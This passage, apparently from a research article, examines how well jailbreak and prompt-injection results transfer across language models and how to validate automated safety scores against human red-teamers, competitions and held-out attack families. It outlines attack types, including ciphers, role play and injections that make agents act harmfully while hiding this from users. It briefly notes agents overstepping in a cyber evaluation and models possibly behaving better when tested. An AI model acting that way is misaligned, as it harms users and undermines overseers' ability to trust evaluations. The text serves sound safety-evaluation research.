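A correlation of 0.811 is still high. Its square is 0.66, so one model's failure rates account for about two thirds of the variation in the other's. The correlation helps a tester decide which known prompts to try first, but it is much less useful for declaring a model safe, because about 39% of the jailbreaks that worked reliably on one model did not work reliably on its sister model, and the same would hold in the other direction.

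The models in this study had at most 1 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards. Larger models might share more weaknesses or fewer. The automated judge also missed many refusals. When two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers by hand, pairs from the same run were still more alike than pairs from separate runs, but the difference was somewhat smaller than with the judge's labels.

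Attacks adapted to one target carried over much less well among large commercial models. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attacks unchanged. The attacks worked again on the same target in 67% of trials, but on the other two targets in only 12%. Attacks developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, while those developed against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114, so a test made of attacks that once worked on Gemini would make GPT-5.4 look very safe.

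Even models with nearly the same name can differ in how vulnerable they are to an attack. In the red-team study of Claude models, a one-shot persuasion attack succeeded in 0.42% of attempts against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1, about 18 times as often.

### What old tests can still predict

Old results do carry some information, because some requests are harder for attackers to get answered than others, whichever model they attack. For each model, Hughes and colleagues ranked their 159 requests by how many altered copies it took to get a harmful answer. The rankings for most pairs of models had a Spearman correlation of 0.6 to 0.8. Squaring those values shows that one model's ranking accounts for 36% to 64% of the variation in another's.

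For one model with a defence called circuit breaking, the correlations with other models were only 0.3 to 0.5, which corresponds to 9% to 25% of the variation. Hughes and colleagues take this as a sign that the defence protects in a different way. Old results may therefore be least informative about models with new kinds of protection, where a laboratory knows the least about safety.

The experiment also varied the models but not the attack. It shows that a request that is hard to get past one model is often hard to get past another, but it doesn't test whether the same requests stay hard under a new attack. They might, if they are hard because developers trained their models most thoroughly on those subjects. If the protection instead depends on recognising familiar wording, a new form of attack could remove it, as the poems seem to have done.

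Known attacks carry over to other models quite well on average. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of their prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on others. A model from a separate pretraining run on the same text failed on them 93% as often as the first model, and a model trained on different text failed 92% as often. Fang and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 attacks they compared succeeded at least half the time on six or more of the ten models. So when someone publishes a jailbreak that works on one product, the makers of other products have good reason to test it at once.

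The results for individual requests and individual attacks show which subjects a model handles badly and which attacks work on it. Those details could help people prepare for the next attack, but a correlation between rankings doesn't include them.

Money may help developers do well in both rankings. If it also helps them find and fix weaknesses quickly, agreement with Arena could still be indirect evidence of how well their models will resist new attacks. But this is a guess, and a tester would have to check it against attacks that appeared after the ranking.

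### Measuring a rate and finding a failure

Laboratories attack their own models to measure how often a defined set of attacks succeeds, for example to compare this month's version with last month's. They also do it to find failures nobody knew about, so that they can fix them before release.

A test measures an attack success rate by sampling from a defined collection of goals and attacks. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/n, so 300 attempts without a success make a true rate above 1% unlikely. This limit applies only to attempts drawn from the same collection, so even a very large *n* doesn't limit the success rate of an attack that the collection leaves out.

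If an outside ranking reflects safety, agreement with it would be some evidence that the test ranks models correctly on the attacks it contains.

Finding an unknown failure is more like a search, where one success is enough and the number of unsuccessful attempts matters little. Variety among the attackers helps. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the best single attacking model found 15 distinct successful inputs against Claude Opus 4.6, 16 against GPT-5.4 and 24 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Together, the three attackers found 25, 30 and 53 in three times as many battles.

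A good search adapts to each target, so its attack success rates are hard to compare across models, and their correlation with Arena might well be low. That would not be a flaw in the search. Nor would a high correlation show that the search was thorough, since a fixed set of prompts can produce the same ranking every year without finding any new problems.

A search also cannot prove that a model is safe. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". The value of such a failure as evidence of safety depends on who was attacking, what they knew about the defence and how long they kept trying.

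## What evidence would support a safety score better?

A safety score matters because of what people might do with a model after its release. Arena votes are very indirect evidence of that, since they mostly record which ordinary answer a visitor preferred. Votes about safety are more direct evidence, and attacks by skilled people are more direct still. The best evidence would be that the score correctly predicted failures nobody had seen when the laboratory calculated it.

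### Votes about safety

Some voting sites use Chatbot Arena's format but have visitors judge safety. *Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes one called the Safety Arena. A visitor types a prompt and can apply any of 12 ready-made attacks to it, such as putting it into cipher or giving the model a role. Two unnamed models answer, and the visitor rates the answers for helpfulness and safety. A refusal can therefore score low on helpfulness and high on safety, whereas a Chatbot Arena vote combines the two.

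Li and colleagues built the site for the general public, partly to teach people about AI safety. Tutorials show visitors examples of attacks and risks, and an AI tool helps them analyse the answers. This help may make the ratings more consistent. But visitors who follow the tool's analysis are partly repeating a model's judgment, so agreement between their ratings and an automated judge would be weaker evidence than it seems.

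The Safety Arena had too few votes to use in the first Libra-Leaderboard ranking, which scored 26 models. The ranking also combines safety with capability. If *x* is a model's safety score and *y* its capability score, both between 0 and 1, then

combined score = 1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²) / 2)

A model with 0.9 for safety and 0.6 for capability gets 0.71, and so does a model with the two scores reversed. Comparing the safety scores alone with Arena's ranking would be a better test, because the capability half would produce some agreement by itself.

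TSArena, another voting site, shows visitors two anonymous answers to the same adversarial prompt and asks which model handled it better. It launched with 500 comparisons in 12 categories, including financial fraud, self-harm and medical misinformation. That is about 42 per category, less than one for each of the 45 pairs that even ten models form, so a separate ranking for each category would be very unreliable. Its developers also warn that voters may prefer confident-sounding refusals to more thoughtful ones. Even when voters choose the safer answer, their votes don't show whether both answers were dangerous.

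Whether ordinary voters can recognise harm depends on the subject. Most people can spot an insult aimed at an ethnic group, but few can tell whether instructions for making a toxin would work. They might rate a long, useless answer as more dangerous than a short, correct one. A voting site could measure how well its voters recognise harm by mixing in answers that specialists have labelled and counting how many of the harmful ones voters catch. Until it does, its votes are better evidence about obvious harms than about technical ones.

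### Experts who attack and grade

Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a leaderboard retired in January 2025, relied on experts throughout. Ten full-time red-teamers, chosen after three rounds of interviews, wrote 1,000 prompts. To avoid favouring any model, they wrote more than 90% of the prompts without targeting a particular one. The same team graded the answers, using written definitions of low and high harm for each subject. A second person reviewed every grade, and an answer counted as high harm only if three safety specialists independently agreed.

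The written definitions let a laboratory check whether its own test measures the same thing as the ranking. Scale AI classified writing a phishing email as harmful but not highly harmful, and it never counted conspiracy theories as high harm. Because the ranking used only high harm, a laboratory whose automated test covers misinformation shouldn't expect close agreement with the ranking.

Requiring three specialists to agree reduces false alarms but can miss real harm. If each specialist recognised 90% of the highly harmful answers and their mistakes were independent, all three would recognise only about 73% of those answers.

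Even this much expert work didn't separate most of the models. Of the eight, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the fewest violations, at 8 ± 8, and GPT-4 Turbo came sixth, at 20 ± 11. The ranges for the first six models all overlap, so an automated score could differ from this ranking simply because the ranking is noisy.

### Public competitions

Competitions bring in far more attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models about 1.8 million times and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Attackers repeatedly got every model to commit every type of violation in the competition. A selection of their attacks also worked on models that weren't included, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini.

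Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report a later competition with 464 participants and 13 models. All the attacks were prompt injections against AI agents. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign of it. The organisers disguised the models' names differently for each participant, so participants couldn't choose targets by name.

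The attack success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked was much higher, at 13 of 37 for Claude Opus 4.5 and all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The per-attempt rate describes an average attempt, while the per-scenario share is closer to a worst case. A laboratory that wants to validate an automated score should use the measure that matches how its own test counts success.

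Agreement with this competition would also be hard to explain by capability alone. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on the GPQA science exam and found a correlation of −0.31. More capable models tended to be slightly safer, but with only 13 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, which includes zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time on Kimi K2.

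The competition is an imperfect criterion because participants could switch freely between models and scenarios, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. However, most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of attackers had no clear relationship with the success rate. The organisers also tested models without the filters that companies often put around them, so the results don't directly describe the products people use.

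Judging was also automated in most scenarios, with a program checking what the agent had done and a language model judging its final message. If a laboratory's own test uses a similar judge, the two sets of results could agree partly because both judges make the same mistakes. Human attackers therefore provide a fully separate check only if people also decide which attacks succeeded.

### People and machines against the same targets

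Several studies compare human and automated attackers. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model at OpenAI against defending models, rewarding the attacker for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their original task. They then recreated scenarios from the 2025 competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, removed the human attacks, and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. The accompanying post, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%.

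*Agent Against Agent* (2026) tested another automated attacker, PIMiner, on scenarios from the same competition. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) studied people solving a collection of hacking challenges called Crucible, with or without automated tools.

| Study | Target | Automated success | Human success | Why the comparison is uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | 84% | 13% | GPT-Red had trained against GPT models |
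| *Agent Against Agent* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.6% | 1.0% | The human figure averages all attempts, including trial runs |
| *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* | Crucible challenges | 69.5% | 47.6% | People chose their own method, and only 3–5% automated |

The automated attackers did better in all three studies, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Nasr and colleagues point out that open competitions attract beginners and people who submit the same attempt repeatedly, so the average attempt understates what a skilled person can do. Attempts also take different amounts of time, since a program can make thousands while a person writes one. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

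An automated score could still be valid if automated and human attacks had different success rates, as long as both ranked the models in the same order. Validating the score requires results from both kinds of attack on many models, and the GPT-Red comparison covers only one. PIMiner was tested on nine models and had high success rates on all of them except Claude Opus 4.5, which is consistent with the human competition's results. But the model most vulnerable to PIMiner was GPT-4o-mini on the competition's scenarios and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on another set, so the ranking depended partly on the scenarios.

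Human attacks also become less useful as a criterion once models can resist them. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the competition's attacks on GPT-5.6, none worked, and the only recorded success was a grader's error. GPT-Red, which could adapt its attacks, still succeeded at a rate below 4%. A laboratory that used the old attacks to compare new models might find that they all had perfect scores.

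### Cheap tests that predict expensive attacks

A laboratory can't hire experts or run every known attack for each new version of a model, so it would help if a quick test predicted the result of a full one. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) tried this with 33 small open models and 300 harmful requests. The full test used six known attack methods, which together produced 727 inputs for each request. An attack on a request counted as successful if any of these inputs worked.

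They compared this with three tests that needed less computing. One made the harmful request once. Another wrote the beginning of a compliant answer and let the model continue. The third changed the numbers that represent the words inside the model, which requires access to its internals. The more compute-intensive attacks took nearly half an hour of computing per request, while the plain request took about a second.

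The plain request predicted the ranking best. Across model families, its success rate had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with that of the compute-intensive attacks, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two low-compute tests. (Beyer and colleagues give 0.97 in the abstract of a workshop version.) This is about as high as the best correlations between automated quality tests and Arena, but the criterion here is resistance to attack, which is what a safety score should measure.

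Plain requests predicted how the models ranked under resource-intensive attacks much better than they predicted the success rates of those attacks. Plain requests rarely worked more than 5% of the time, except on models that the resource-intensive attacks broke almost every time. A laboratory could therefore use plain requests to decide which of two versions to test further, but a success rate near zero wouldn't show that a model is safe.

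The 0.94 correlation also rests on less independent evidence than 33 models would suggest, because many were variants of the same few base models. The cheap and expensive tests used the same requests and automated judges, so shared errors could have raised the correlation. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, agreement between such similar methods is partly evidence of reliability, not only of validity.

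The method may work less well on safer models. Suppose plain requests succeed 0.1% of the time on one model and 0.3% on another. With 300 requests to each, there is a 30% chance that none succeed and the models tie. Beyer and colleagues expect safer models to need more requests for this reason. Developers could also train a model to refuse plain requests without improving its resistance to disguised ones, and then results on plain requests would no longer predict that resistance.

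### Checking a test on new models and new attacks

A stricter check is to build the test using some models and then try it on others. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) ran existing attacks on four small models and kept 500 prompts chosen to work on as many of those models as possible. The prompts succeeded about 82% of the time, on average, on ten models that had played no part in the selection.

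The ranking of those ten models was fairly stable. When the researchers rebuilt the test without reusing any of the selected prompts, 4 of the 45 pairs of models changed order, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.82. Dropping the Llama family from the four models used to build the test changed the order of 3 pairs. These checks show that the ranking doesn't depend on one set of prompts or one model family, but they don't show that it matches human attackers' results.

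Prompts that work on ordinary models can miss the weaknesses of an unusual one. In the same study, the prompts succeeded 94% of the time on Llama 3.1 70B but only 7% on a version of Llama 3 with circuit breaking, the defence that also gave unusual results in the Best-of-N study. The defence may be that good, or the prompts may work better on other kinds of model. The test can't show which, because no model with this defence was used to select the prompts.

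Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from their competition. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A test built from attacks on weak models can therefore make strong models look safer than they are. A tester should include at least one strong model when building the test.

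*Jailbreak Distillation* tested new models but used the same attack methods throughout, so it does not show whether a safety score also predicts results on new attacks. To check this, a laboratory can leave out a whole family of attacks, such as role play or ciphers, calculate the score from the rest, and compare it with the results on the family left out. It can then repeat this for each family. Suppose six families give correlations of 0.85, 0.80, 0.78, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.10. The average is 0.66, but the 0.10 is the most useful result because it identifies a type of attack whose results the score would not have predicted.

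The attack families have to differ substantially. If the test contains one kind of role play and the tester holds out another, the check is too easy. A better check is to freeze the scores on a set date and test them against attacks published afterwards, so that nobody can have adjusted the scores to fit the attacks, even unintentionally.

The attack success rates on the held-out families matter as well as the correlations. GPT-5.6 failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, according to OpenAI. But Wallace and colleagues had kept some tasks, classes of attack and all coding agents out of its training, and on these the model failed between 11% and just under 50% of the time. Novelty doesn't explain the whole difference, because the held-out attacks were particularly strong and labelling errors may have raised the failure rates. Still, a buyer who saw only the 0.05% figure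 would get a very different impression of the model.

### Comparing scores with later incidents

The most direct evidence would be a finding that models with better scores cause fewer incidents after release. No published study seems to have tested this for attack success rates, and few incidents are known. OpenAI describes 19 cases in which agents overstepped in a cyber evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another laboratory's models. Nobody can calculate rates from these counts without the number of runs for each model. The agents were also taking part in a test rather than responding to criminals.

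Incident counts from ordinary use are hard to compare between models. A popular model will have more incidents because more people use it, and a company that looks harder will find more. Even if two models had equal use and one had twice the incident rate of the other, a study would need roughly 70 confirmed incidents across both models to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Companies could make such studies possible by publishing the number of confirmed misuse incidents per million conversations, using a common definition of misuse.

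Test results would also predict later behaviour badly if models recognised tests and behaved better in them than in ordinary use.

### Measuring safety and capability in two ways

A laboratory can check for several of these problems at once by measuring both safety and capability, each by an automated method and by people. It measures safety automatically with its own attack test. For the human measure of safety, experts attack the models and other experts judge the answers. Benchmarks measure capability automatically, and specialists measure it by marking the models' work on ordinary professional tasks.

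Five experts who each spent ten hours attacking each of 24 models from many developers would need 1,200 hours in total. They should not know the models' names, and each should attack the models in a different order. Attackers learn from each model, so if they all used the same order, they would all be better prepared for the same last few models.

The four measurements give six correlations. A higher score means a safer or more capable model. The numbers below are invented to illustrate a sound safety test and a poor one whose scores mostly follow capability.

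| Measurements compared | Expected if the safety test is valid | Sound test | Poor test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated safety and human safety | High | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Automated capability and human capability | High | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Automated safety and automated capability | Lower | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Human safety and human capability | Lower | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Automated safety and human capability | Lowest | 0.20 | 0.70 |
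| Human safety and automated capability | Lowest | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The sound test agrees with expert attackers much more than with either measure of capability. The poor test does the opposite.

Arena would take the place of human capability, so the correlation between a safety score and Arena belongs in the fifth row. If Arena gave the same results as the specialists, the sound test would correlate with it at 0.20 and the poor test at 0.70, so a laboratory that chose its safety test by agreement with Arena would choose the poor one.

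Safety and capability might really go together among current models. If so, the human measurements of the two would also correlate strongly, and a high figure in the fifth row would be less worrying. The laboratory therefore needs all six correlations and can't apply a fixed limit to one of them.

Even with 24 models, the correlations are uncertain enough that their 95% intervals overlap. The interval around 0.75 runs from about 0.45 to 0.90, and the interval around 0.20 runs from about −0.23 to 0.56. With 60 models, the intervals would be about 0.59 to 0.85 and −0.06 to 0.43, which don't overlap. A laboratory with fewer models can repeatedly resample the developers, recalculate both correlations each time, and count how often their order reverses. This compares the correlations directly and accounts for similarities among models from the same developer.

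### What a report should state

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish a description of what happened in a test from the broader claim that one system is safer than another. A report that 15% of attacks succeeded needs little more than the results. A report that uses those results to call a model safe, or safer than a rival, should also state:

- **The threat being tested.** This includes which goals and answers count as harmful, how many tries the attacker had, and whether the attacks were developed against the target itself or copied from another model.
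- **The models.** Readers need to know how many there were, how the laboratory chose them and how many came from each developer.
- **The correlation and its interval.** The report should name the outside measure and its date, and give the result with each developer left out in turn.
- **The correlation after adjusting for capability.** It belongs next to the unadjusted figure, along with the capability measure used.
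- **The judge's errors on each model.** The report should give both the share of harm the judge missed and its rate of false alarms, based on human labels for every target.
- **Results on attack families held out of the test.** These should include the attack success rates as well as the correlations, and the worst family as well as the average.
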